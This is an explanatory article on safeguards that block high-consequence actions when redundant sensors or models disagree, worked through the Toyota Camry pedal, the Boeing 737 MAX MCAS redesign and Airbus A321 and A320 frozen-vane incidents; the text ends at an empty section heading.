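# Blocking high-consequence AI actions when redundant sensors or models disagree

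## What a disagreement trigger is and how it can fail

A disagreement trigger is a safeguard that compares the outputs of redundant sensors, programs or models and blocks an action when those outputs differ too much. Engineers build such triggers into aircraft, cars and warning networks, and designers of machine-learning systems have borrowed the idea. If two devices that do the same job give very different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and a dangerous action should not go ahead on an answer that may be wrong. Most of the difficulty with these triggers arises because two devices can agree and both be wrong.

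The accelerator pedal in a Toyota Camry is a small example of a disagreement trigger. Starting with the 2002 model, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle (the valve that lets air into the engine) with electronics. After drivers reported cars that sped up on their own, the American road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the system. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes how the pedal works. Two sensors each turn the pedal's position into a voltage between 0 and 5 volts. By design, the second reads 0.8 volts higher than the first, and the engine computer accepts the readings as long as the gap is within 0.4 volts of 0.8. If the gap stays outside that range for about half a second, the computer stores a fault code and enters a "limp-home" mode. The throttle can then open only 10 to 15 degrees beyond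 idle, which is enough to reach the roadside or drive home slowly.

### Four parts and four outcomes

All disagreement triggers have the same four parts, though their hardware varies a great deal. The channels are the redundant sensors, programs or models whose outputs the system compares, such as the two pedal sensors. The disagreement index is a number that grows as those outputs move apart. For the pedal, it is how far the measured gap is from the normal 0.8 volts; for a group of neural networks, it might be the variance or entropy of their predictions. The threshold is the index value above which the system blocks the action. For the pedal, it is 0.4 volts, and the index must stay above it for half a second. A trip occurs when the index crosses the threshold and the block takes effect. Escalation is the response to a trip, which can be a safer default such as limp-home mode, a further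 check, or a decision by a human.

Some proposals for AI use the same parts. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends running several identical AI components, such as two brake controllers, and accepting a result only when they reach consensus. A user or operator can review the rejected results. CSIRO notes that the extra components cost money to run and that reaching consensus takes time.

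Any single comparison ends in one of four ways.

| | The proposed action is sound | The proposed action is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Channels close together** | Agreement on the right answer: the action goes ahead | Agreed error: the action goes ahead and does harm |
| **Channels far apart** | False alarm: the system blocks a good action | Useful trip: the system blocks a bad action |

The table's columns classify the action, not the hardware, which affects how false alarms are counted. Suppose the second pedal sensor breaks while the first still reads correctly. A mechanic will find a real fault, but the table counts this as a false alarm because the car blocked a valid request for power. Agreed errors are harder to detect, because the trigger does nothing and usually leaves no record. NASA's engineers therefore spent much of their effort looking for failures that could open the throttle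 without storing a fault code.

### Detecting a fault and locating it

When the two pedal sensors differ, something is wrong, but the difference does not show which sensor is at fault. Sailors had the same problem with chronometers, the precise clocks they used to work out longitude. An old rule was to go to sea with one or three but never two, because with three clocks, the two that match identify the odd one out. The rule makes sense for navigators, who need a time to steer by. For a trigger, however, two clocks are more useful than one, because a difference between them gives a warning that a single clock cannot. A system that only has to refuse an action can use that warning without knowing which clock is wrong.

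Satellite navigation follows the same pattern, in which one source beyond the minimum can detect a fault and two can locate it, but the minimum is higher. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to compute a position. National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that with a fifth, the receiver may be able to detect a large error but not tell which satellite caused it. With six or more, it may be able to identify the faulty one. FAA (2009), a briefing by the American aviation regulator, gave the same counts and allowed a barometric altitude reading to replace one satellite.

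Designs with only two channels can partly get around this by also testing each channel on its own. In the Camry, a broken wire or a short to ground pulls a sensor's voltage below the range a working pedal produces, and the engine computer has a separate fault code for this on each sensor. It can then use the other sensor to run the throttle within the limp-home limit. These tests catch crude failures, but a sensor that drifts to a plausible wrong value passes its own test, and only the comparison catches it.

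With three or more channels, a designer can use either voting or triggering. A voter picks an answer, such as the majority or the middle value, and the system continues. A trigger blocks the action. If three altimeters read 10,000, 10,020 and 14,000 feet, a voter would use 10,020, while a trigger would disconnect any function that depends on altitude. Many real systems do both, voting while three channels work and switching to a trigger once only two remain. Voting keeps the service running, but it relies on the majority being right. When two channels share an error, the voter discards the one correct reading.

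Yes-or-no decisions generally use a k-of-n rule, which allows an action only if at least k of n channels approve it. Changing k reduces the errors in one column of the table above and increases those in the other. In a hypothetical system with three channels, each channel approves 1% of unsafe actions and refuses 1% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the others'.

| Approvals required | Unsafe action gets through | Sound action blocked |
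|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The middle row is an ordinary majority vote. Requiring three approvals instead of two makes false approvals about 300 times rarer and false blocks about 100 times more common, and whether that is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Adding channels can reduce both error rates (requiring three approvals out of five would put each at about 0.001%), but only if the channels' errors are independent. The figures in the table depend almost entirely on that assumption.

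The pedal follows a two-of-two rule, so both sensors must show a pressed pedal before the throttle opens. If either sensor shows a released pedal while the engine is running above 2,500 revolutions per minute, the computer cuts fuel. NASA describes the arrangement as redundant for closing the throttle but not for opening it, which is the right design if the worst thing the system can do is accelerate.

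### Noise, thresholds and persistence

Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so a threshold of zero would trip all the time. How far above zero it must be depends on the noise. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and each adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Variances add, so the difference between the readings has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. A threshold of 4 units is 2.83 of those standard deviations from zero, and a normally distributed difference exceeds it in either direction about 0.5% of the time. At ten readings a second, that produces a false alarm roughly every 21 seconds.

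Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the trigger less sensitive. At 6 units, false alarms fall to about one every 75 minutes, which is still far too many for most purposes. A sensor with a constant error of 5 units crosses a threshold of 4 on 76% of readings, but a threshold of 6 on only 24%.

The usual remedy is to require the difference to persist. If the trigger needs five readings in a row beyond 4 units, chance alone produces such a run about once in 1,400 years, while the sensor that is off by 5 units still trips it after a little over a second on average. The 1,400-year figure is unrealistic, however, because it assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last. Electrical interference or a gust of wind lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so the five readings it affects are closer to one independent reading than to five.

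Waiting for a disagreement to persist also takes time, and some actions allow little delay. Advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM) cross-checks satellite signals during flight, including the approach to landing. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* by ARAIM TSG, the group of American and European specialists developing the scheme, pilots on certain approaches must be warned of any hazardously misleading information within six seconds. The waiting period can take up only part of that time.

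Thresholds can also change. Toyota's software used a narrow band in normal driving and a wider one after someone reconnected the battery or the computer recorded a mismatch between the pedal sensors. The wide band avoids nuisance faults while the software relearns the pedal's resting position, but it also accepts pairs of readings that the narrow band would reject. NASA tested a defective pedal from a car whose owner had complained and found that, under particular conditions, the limp-home limit could fail to hold on later engine starts. The throttle could jump to 15 degrees, but releasing the pedal or braking overcame this.

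### Errors that channels share

Persistence and a well-chosen threshold deal with false alarms. They do nothing about two channels that are wrong together, and here the probability depends less on how good each channel is than on whether their errors coincide. Let each of two channels err with probability p, and let φ (phi) be the error correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient between the events "the first channel errs" and "the second channel errs". It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the channels always err together. Then

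P(both fail) = p² + φ·p(1 − p).

The first term is the joint failure rate if the channels fail independently. The second is the covariance of the two failures, since each has a variance of p(1 − p). At p = 1%, independence gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%. With φ = 0.3, the rate is about 0.31%, or about 31 times as high. When one channel is wrong, the other is then also wrong in about 31% of cases, instead of 1%.

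If channel failures are correlated, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor when the channels are more reliable. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying these rates gives at most one joint failure in 100 million demands, but they call that argument naive. With φ = 0.3, the formula gives about one joint failure in 33,000 demands, 3,000 times the rate under independence. Even φ = 0.001, a correlation that few experiments could distinguish from zero, multiplies joint failures by eleven.

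Testing cannot justify multiplying the components' failure probabilities, because observing their joint failures would take on the order of 100 million trials. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with a general limit of testing. A system that has run n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running another n, so supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing. They also see no strong reason to expect components to fail independently, because some situations are hard to interpret and every component may get them wrong. Their example is a crash in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a driverless one. Even if the driverless car used many separately trained models, it is doubtful that any of their training sets contained such a scene.

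Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several channels fail, such as ice on every sensor, a bug in shared code, or a gap in shared training data. CSIRO's pattern looks weak here because it uses identical components. Identical hardware units can still break at different times, and comparing them will catch the broken one. But two copies of one model that receive the same input will normally make the same mistake, so their agreement seems to offer little protection against the unethical decisions the pattern is meant to prevent. Channels with different designs should do better. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity raises reliability, but they find it very difficult to quantify the gain or to show that it exists in a particular system.

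An agreed error requires both channels to fail, but two failed channels don't always agree. (For numerical readings, the requirement holds if a failure means an error too large to pass the comparison.) If two sensors are wrong by different enough amounts, the trigger will still trip. Toyota used this by offsetting the two signals by 0.8 volts, so that if the signal wires touch and their voltages converge, the gap falls outside the accepted band. By NASA's count, about 86% of all possible pairs of voltages would have set off a fault code, and only about 7% both looked valid and called for a large throttle opening. These percentages are shares of the possible pairs, not the chances that a real fault would produce them. Yes-or-no questions lack this protection because two wrong answers are always the same.

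NASA found one physical route to an agreed error in the pedal. In the defective assembly, a tin whisker, a hair-thin metal crystal that can grow from tin plating, had formed a partial short circuit between the two sensor outputs. Without such a connection, two faults must occur within half a second of each other, or the first will trip the system alone. With it, a first fault mild enough to stay inside the accepted band can go unnoticed until a second occurs months later. NASA thought this the most plausible of the double faults it considered, mainly for the later type of pedal sensor. Warranty records and measurements on six cars from complainants showed no sign of the required faults. NASA did not find the electronics a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers reported, but added that the absence of proof did not rule it out.

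### Where holding back is safe

A disagreement trigger is only as safe as whatever takes over when it blocks an action. Blocking a bank transfer is mostly harmless because the payment can wait an hour while a clerk reviews it. An aircraft, however, can't stop in flight. If its computer stops using the airspeed sensors, the aircraft must still be controlled by a pilot, through a simpler control law, or with a different set of instruments.

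A car falls in between. NASA points out that switching off the engine at every mismatch may create a new hazard by stranding the vehicle. Toyota's design instead matches the response to the part that has failed. A bad pedal sensor puts the car in limp-home mode. When the two throttle-position sensors disagree, the computer cuts power to the throttle motor and springs hold the valve slightly above idle. The engine shuts down only if the processor fails or the throttle sticks open with too much air flowing through it.

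Nuclear plants have a recognised safe state, but even there operators prefer to avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems: one runs the plant efficiently, a second corrects it when it strays from a safe range, and a third shuts it down. The second system cannot guarantee safety by itself, but it prevents many emergency shutdowns. They suggest something similar for driverless cars. Suppose the main driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A second perception system that also detects an obstruction could have prompted a lane change much earlier. This extra system may add false alarms, but an unnecessary lane change is usually less disruptive than an unnecessary emergency stop.

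Escalation to a human also depends on how much time is available. An operator has time to review a disputed loan decision but will usually be too late to review a disputed braking decision. In the braking case, the system needs a default that is safe enough to hold until the human can take over, and in some situations no such default exists.

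## The Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors that must agree before the computer acts

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a disagreement between two sensors can block an automatic command that pushes the nose down. Blocking the command is a good default because the aircraft can fly safely without it. Boeing added this safeguard only after two crashes. Before then, the aircraft had both sensors, but the computer acted on only one of them.

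The sensors are two small vanes, one on each side of the 737's nose, that swing to line up with the airflow. They measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the air flowing past it. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a faulty vane can also corrupt the airspeed and altitude that the pilots see, because the computers use the angle to calculate both.

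The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack is high. FAA (2020), the American regulator's summary of its review of the redesign, attributes the need for MCAS to the MAX's engines, which are larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS tilts the nose down so that the pilot has to pull harder to keep it up. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command takes just over nine seconds.

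Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On each flight, one vane reported a falsely high angle and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which gave another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount further, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several commands, pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up. The Lion Air flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the column.

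The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that a repair company had miscalibrated. On the next flight, the last before the crash, the recorder logged a 21-degree gap between the two sensors from shortly after the start of the takeoff roll. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault, but MCAS used only one.

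### The 5.5-degree comparison

Both flight control computers now receive both readings and compare them. The disagreement index is the difference between the left and right angles, and MCAS may use the readings while this difference is at or below the threshold of 5.5 degrees. If the difference stays above the threshold for a set time, which the FAA does not specify, the computers switch off MCAS for the rest of the flight. They also switch off Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as airspeed changes. The comparison starts once the pilots have retracted the flaps, which is also when MCAS becomes able to act.

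Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The FAA justifies the limit on those grounds rather than with a false-alarm rate.

Sudden failures are easy to catch this way. If a bird breaks off a vane, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and the reading jumps to a high value. The Lion Air gap was almost four times the limit. A slow drift is harder to catch because the comparison considers only the size of the gap, so a sensor that has drifted by 3 degrees can stay in use for the whole flight.

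While the gap is within the limit, MCAS receives the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and the software's own previous output. Boeing added this rule, called middle-value select, to deal with a sensor whose reading swings back and forth slightly. If the left vane reads a steady 3 degrees, the right swings between 1 and 5, and the previous output was 3, the middle value stays at 3 and the swings have no effect.

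The rule also reduces the effect of a steady offset in one sensor. The output moves only when both readings have passed it, so it follows the lower reading as the angle rises and the higher reading as the angle falls. If one sensor reads 5 degrees too high, MCAS still starts at the right angle because the lower reading is correct, but it resets late. If one sensor reads 5 degrees too low, MCAS starts late instead.

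When the FAA consulted on the redesign, one member of the public raised such offsets. The agency replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that made the redesign compulsory, that it had tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the design safe. A panel of specialists who had not worked on the original certification also examined the design. Its report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), lists a 5.4-degree disagreement among the conditions the panel flew in a simulator.

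If a wire breaks in one sensor's circuit, the aircraft marks that sensor's reading as invalid, and the flight control computers stop comparing the two sensors and let MCAS continue on the other one. MCAS then relies on a single vane, as it did before the crashes, even though a disagreement between the sensors would have switched it off. Several respondents, including the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA), objected to keeping MCAS available after certain sensor failures. The FAA accepted the arrangement because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then act only once.

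### Limits that do not depend on the sensors

Even when the sensor readings are wrong, MCAS may act only once each time the measured angle of attack rises above its activation level, and the angle must fall well below that level before MCAS can act again. Using the trim switches no longer resets MCAS. The computers also track how far the stabiliser has moved since MCAS first acted. If it has moved too far, they switch off MCAS and Speed Trim while the pilots can still keep the aircraft level with the column alone.

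During the review, Boeing and the FAA also found an extremely rare computer fault that could move the stabiliser and that a pilot would have had to counter promptly. Each computer now calculates what the stabiliser command should be and compares the result with the commands being sent. If they differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes control and blocks the other computer's commands.

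For this check, the standby computer uses the same sensor data as the one in control. Separate data can cause false alarms. During Boeing's test flights, differences between the computers' inputs turned on a warning light, and Boeing had to revise the software. But with shared data, the check cannot catch a bad sensor, because both computers work from the same wrong angle. Boeing met a similar problem with a related monitor. To reduce nuisance trips, it let the standby computer use the other's elevator commands directly, but a fault could corrupt that shared signal, so Boeing added another monitor to check it.

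### The AOA DISAGREE alert and the crew's part

The AOA DISAGREE alert compares the same two vanes, but it only warns the pilots and doesn't block any action. A message appears on each pilot's main display when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds in a row. A steady gap of 7 degrees would therefore switch off MCAS without producing the message. The gap on the Lion Air flight exceeded both thresholds.

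Boeing intended the alert to be standard on the MAX, as it was on the previous generation of 737s. The display software mistakenly tied it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the alert worked only on aircraft with that gauge. According to the FAA, the error was discovered only after the MAX entered service. The new software enables the alert on every aircraft and keeps the message on screen below 400 feet, where the old software could remove it.

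When the sensors fail the 5.5-degree comparison, caution lights come on, and one labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL stays lit for the rest of the flight. The crew has nothing urgent to do. According to the checklist, the stabiliser will no longer adjust itself as speed changes, and mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight. An AOA DISAGREE alert requires more work because the faulty vane may also have distorted the airspeed reading. Pilots use the Airspeed Unreliable checklist to work out which airspeed display to trust. A separate checklist covers a stabiliser that moves when it should not. Its early steps are to control the nose with the column and the speed with the engines, and its last is to grasp the trim wheel and hold it still.

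Even when MCAS is blocked, a vane that reads high can still set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Several pilots' unions wanted a checklist step for silencing a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA left the step out after its crews tried it in 42 simulator tests. The crews could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one pilot had to leave his seat.

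### Flying without MCAS, and errors on both sides

The FAA allows a failure to disable a system if the aircraft can still fly and land safely without it. If safe flight depends on the system, it must keep working after any single failure. MCAS falls under the more lenient rule because it changes how the controls feel, and the pilot can control the aircraft without it. In normal flight, the MAX should never reach the angles at which MCAS acts. If a pilot does reach them with MCAS off, the column is lighter than it should be, but pushing it forward still lowers the nose. FAA pilots flew tests to confirm that the aircraft could continue and land after a complete failure of MCAS and Speed Trim.

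A false alarm therefore does little harm in flight, though it can ground the aircraft afterwards. An error shared by both sensors is more dangerous. If both vanes jumped to the same falsely high angle during flight, the difference between their readings would stay near zero and MCAS could push the nose down. The FAA responds that birds would have to damage both vanes at the same moment and in the same way. If they struck one vane after the other, the first strike would already have switched MCAS off. If both vanes did fail together, MCAS would act only once, and tests showed that pilots could control the result with the column, the trim switches or both.

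Like a bird strike, a calibration mistake could affect both sensors. One such mistake contributed to the Lion Air crash, and a repair shop could make the same mistake on two sensors. A large shared error present from takeoff might not set off MCAS, because MCAS now activates only if the reading rises from below the activation level after the flaps are up. A smaller shared error could make MCAS act too early in a steep turn. Maintenance is the main protection against these errors. The sensor's manufacturer added an independent final check to its repair manual, and airlines had to test both sensors on every MAX before returning it to service.

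### The case for a third source

BALPA, the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight and other respondents asked the FAA to require at least three angle-of-attack values. With three values, the computers could discard one that disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running. Some suggested a synthetic value, which software derives from other data, because the vanes that measure angle of attack are exposed to weather and birds. The FAA refused, saying the aircraft does not need MCAS after a failure.

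Requiring the two angle-of-attack vanes to agree before MCAS acts is a good solution for MCAS itself. It helps less when pilots face two conflicting airspeeds and a false stall warning. They would benefit from knowing which vane to distrust, and a third source would help them most if it did not fail for the same reasons as the vanes.

American law now requires a further change to every 737 MAX. FAA (2025), a notice on how the agency will apply the law, reports that Boeing proposed a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" for the 737-10, the largest model. Boeing describes five software monitors that check the two existing vanes. It mentions no third vane and, despite the system's name, no separately calculated angle.

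Each monitor checks whether a vane behaves as a working vane should. The vane should swing briefly to a high angle at liftoff, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. After a bird strike, a vane may swing very high and its anti-ice heater may lose current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an AOA FAIL message shows the pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault. Boeing has also added a switch that silences the stick shaker.

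In principle, these checks can catch two vanes that are wrong together, because neither vane serves as the standard for the other. A small calibration error might still pass them. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and say the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is the manufacturer's own test on past failures. Boeing doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised, though it could have counted them using the many flights with healthy vanes in the same records.

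The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, according to *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) from the aviation news service CAPA. Boeing expected to begin deliveries in the following months. For the rest of the family, AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that newly certificated aircraft must have the enhanced system from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026. Until airlines update them, the aircraft still in service rely on the comparison between two vanes.

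## The Airbus A321: two frozen sensors that outvoted a correct one

The groups that asked for a third angle-of-attack value on the 737 MAX wanted its computers to be able to discard a faulty sensor and keep working. Airbus's A320 family, which includes the A321, already does this with three angle-of-attack vanes. On 5 November 2014, two of the three vanes on an A321 froze at almost the same angle. The flight control computers used the readings from the frozen pair, pushed the nose down, and then discarded the vane that still worked.

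On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Nobody was hurt. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in their *Interim Report* (2015).

### A limit that fell below the frozen reading

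Each vane feeds its own air data reference unit (ADR), which calculates the aircraft's angle of attack and passes it to the flight control computers. If the angle exceeds a limit, the computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. The limit is lower at higher Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound).

The aircraft took off in rain. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C outside, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving within about a minute of each other. The flight recorder shows them constant at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives a single figure of 4.5. The sensors' manufacturer later examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage.

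At first the frozen readings did no harm, because they were close enough to the third vane's to pass the comparison. But as the Mach number rose, the limit fell towards them. The captain noticed the warning band on his speed display growing unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to gain speed, which is a sensible response when an aircraft really is too slow, but in this case the extra speed lowered the limit further.

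At 08:03:52 the crew disengaged the autopilot. This lowered the angle at which the protection acts from a full degree above the limit to the limit itself, which was then 4.2 degrees, so the reading of 4.5 degrees triggered it at once. Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the computers stop pushing. But the frozen vanes kept reading 4.5 degrees however far the nose dropped, so the computers continued to push it down.

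The co-pilot pulled his sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back. Even so, the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot switched off, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled out at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where it had started.

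He could recover because, while the protection is active, the sidestick's position commands an angle of attack, and pulling it fully back commands the maximum the computers allow. That maximum was 5.8 degrees when the protection started, above the frozen reading of 4.5, so pulling back could still raise the nose. But the maximum falls as the Mach number rises. If it had dropped below the frozen reading, even pulling fully back might not have stopped the descent. At Mach 0.79, the crew needed about two-thirds of the stick's travel to stay level, so they still had some margin.

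### Distance from the mean

The disagreement index on the A321 is each reading's distance from the mean of all three readings. The computers reject an ADR if its reading is too far from the mean. The BFU doesn't give the threshold.

If two vanes are stuck at an angle s and the third correctly reads c, the mean is (2s + c)/3. Each stuck vane is |c − s|/3 from the mean. The correct vane is twice as far from it, at 2|c − s|/3, so it always crosses the threshold first. The table below applies this to two vanes stuck at 4.5 degrees while the true angle falls, using illustrative values for the true angle.

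| True angle | Mean of the three | Each frozen vane's distance from the mean | Correct vane's distance from the mean | Correct vane's distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5° | 4.5° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 3.0° | 4.0° | 0.5° | 1.0° | 1.5° |
| 1.5° | 3.5° | 1.0° | 2.0° | 3.0° |
| 0° | 3.0° | 1.5° | 3.0° | 4.5° |

The correct reading can be the farthest from the mean even when the two frozen values differ. This happens whenever the correct reading is farther from the nearer frozen value than the frozen values are from each other. With vanes stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, it happens once the true angle falls below 3.8 degrees.

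Replacing the mean with the median, the middle of the three values, would make the computers reject the correct vane sooner. When two vanes are frozen at the same wrong reading, that reading is the median, so the correct vane's distance from the median is the full gap |c − s|. With a threshold of 2.5 degrees, the median rule rejects the correct vane at a gap of 2.5 degrees and the mean rule at 3.75.

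The median works better when only one sensor fails badly. If one vane jumps to 20 degrees while two healthy ones read 3, the mean is about 8.7, and the healthy vanes are 5.7 degrees from it. A threshold of 5 degrees would reject all three. Measured from the median, only the broken vane exceeds the threshold. Both rules work only if the two sensors that agree are correct.

The computers rejected ADR 3 at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began, so the rejection did not cause the dive. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 pass the comparison, the computers calculate with those two alone and use the third only as a check. The check did not trigger during the climb because the true angle was still close to the frozen reading. By the time the two differed enough to trigger it, the aircraft was already descending, and the computers rejected the correct vane.

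### Fifty-five minutes to find the switch

The captain had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level. The crew could not engage the autopilot, and the protection limited how far the trim could help hold the nose up. They confirmed that their airspeed was right by checking it against the expected pitch and engine power, but found no applicable procedure in their handbook. They restarted two of the computers, which changed nothing.

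At 08:11 the aircraft automatically sent the airline's technicians a message containing all three angle-of-attack values. The crew began writing to the technicians at 08:24. Among other symptoms, they reported a fault message, "PH6 AOA3", which pointed to the third sensor, the only one that worked. The technicians suggested reading out the angles and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. The crew tried this at 08:36, but it made no difference because the flight control computers were already ignoring ADR 3. The crew then switched the unit back on.

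At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen at too high an angle. They suggested switching off ADRs 1 and 2, then added five minutes later that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59, 55 minutes after the upset began. The computers had already rejected ADR 3, so losing a second unit made them change from "normal law" to "alternate law", a simpler way of controlling the aircraft with fewer automatic protections. They stopped pushing the nose down, and the autopilot worked again. The computers governing the protection now accepted an angle only from a frozen vane, but they no longer used it to prevent a stall. The aircraft landed at 09:49.

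Within five weeks, on 8 December 2014, Airbus warned airlines that if two or three vanes stuck at the same angle, a rising Mach number could set off the protection, and pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. It gave pilots a procedure that involved switching off two of the three ADRs. The next day, Europe's aviation regulator made the procedure compulsory and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. Airbus and the regulator issued similar instructions for the larger A330 and A340.

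The pilots do not have to work out which vanes are wrong, because losing any two units removes the protection. The procedure also works if all three vanes stick at once, a fault that comparing them would not reveal. However, it relies on the crew recognising the problem quickly, and Airbus described it as provisional. A later American rule, listed by the US Department of Transportation, replaced the emergency procedure with a requirement that airlines replace certain sensors, and inspect others and test their heating. This makes a common-cause failure less likely but does not change how the computers vote.

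### Perpignan, 2008: the protection that stayed silent

Six years earlier, two frozen vanes had contributed to a fatal A320 accident, according to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before it went back to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without properly masking the gaps around the vanes. Water got into at least two of the sensors. Their outer vanes are heated but their insides are not, so the water froze at about 32,000 feet. Vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 3.7.

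These angles are close to those on the Lufthansa flight, but they had the opposite effect. The Lufthansa aircraft was flying fast, so the limit was low and the frozen readings were above it. At Perpignan the crew was deliberately flying slowly to test the stall protection. The limit is higher at low speed, so the frozen readings stayed below it whatever the aircraft did. The protection therefore could not activate when the captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for it.

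Vane 3 was still moving and set off a stall warning at 99 knots. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings drifted apart. The control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to "direct law", which has even fewer protections and no automatic trim. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The captain neither moved it back by hand nor reduced the engines' thrust, and he could not hold the nose down with the stick alone. The aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

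Sensor comparison failed in two different ways on this flight. The frozen vanes gave matching wrong readings, so the protection did not activate. Later, the aircraft's motion made the airspeed readings diverge, and this disagreement disabled the automatic trim when the crew most needed it. The investigators also blamed the low altitude and the crew's lack of training for checks such as the slow-flight test. The crew began that test at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual required at least 10,000.

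### What it costs to switch the protection off

The A321's computers could have stopped using the stall protection whenever the vanes disagreed by a large amount, instead of looking for a vane to discard. On the Lufthansa flight, this would have turned off the protection automatically at 08:04:54, rather than leaving the crew to do it at 08:59. It would not have prevented the start of the dive, because the readings were still too close together then. It would also remove the protection every time a single vane failed, whereas the present vote keeps it on.

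Whether that trade would be worth making depends on how often vanes freeze in pairs. BFU collected airlines' analyses of flights on which a sensor had wrongly given a constant value, but the airlines had used different methods, and BFU left the probability of a repeat to further work. No final report with an estimate appears to have followed. As a rough guide, the joint-failure formula implies that if single failures are rare and the error correlation between vanes is 0.01, about 100 flights would lose the protection through a vane failure for every flight on which two vanes failed together.

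A crew can manage without the protection but has more to do. AAIB (2013), a bulletin from Britain's air accident investigators, describes an A321 that changed to alternate law, apparently because its three angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. AeroInside's *British Airways A321 at London on Apr 20th 2012, unreliable airspeeds* adds that the crew realised the bad readings might produce false stall warnings. They declared an urgency, diverted to Stansted and landed safely in direct law.

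An A320 approaching Heathrow on 6 July 2026 had two stall warnings. The French investigation bureau, BEA, gives the British investigators' preliminary account in its notice *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*. An ADR failed and set off the first warning, and the crew flew on in alternate law and sent an urgency call. The second warning came at 3,000 feet and was followed by what the notice calls a "possible aggressive recovery". The crew raised the call to a mayday and landed without further trouble. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports that the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery, and that the investigators have not said it actually stalled.

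The investigators have not yet explained the failure, so it is too early to blame a disagreement trigger. The notice mentions one failed ADR, whereas this aircraft type normally changes to alternate law after losing two. The incident does show that after such a change, a crew close to the ground must judge for themselves whether a stall warning is real, with less automatic help if it is.

### Estimating the angle from other instruments

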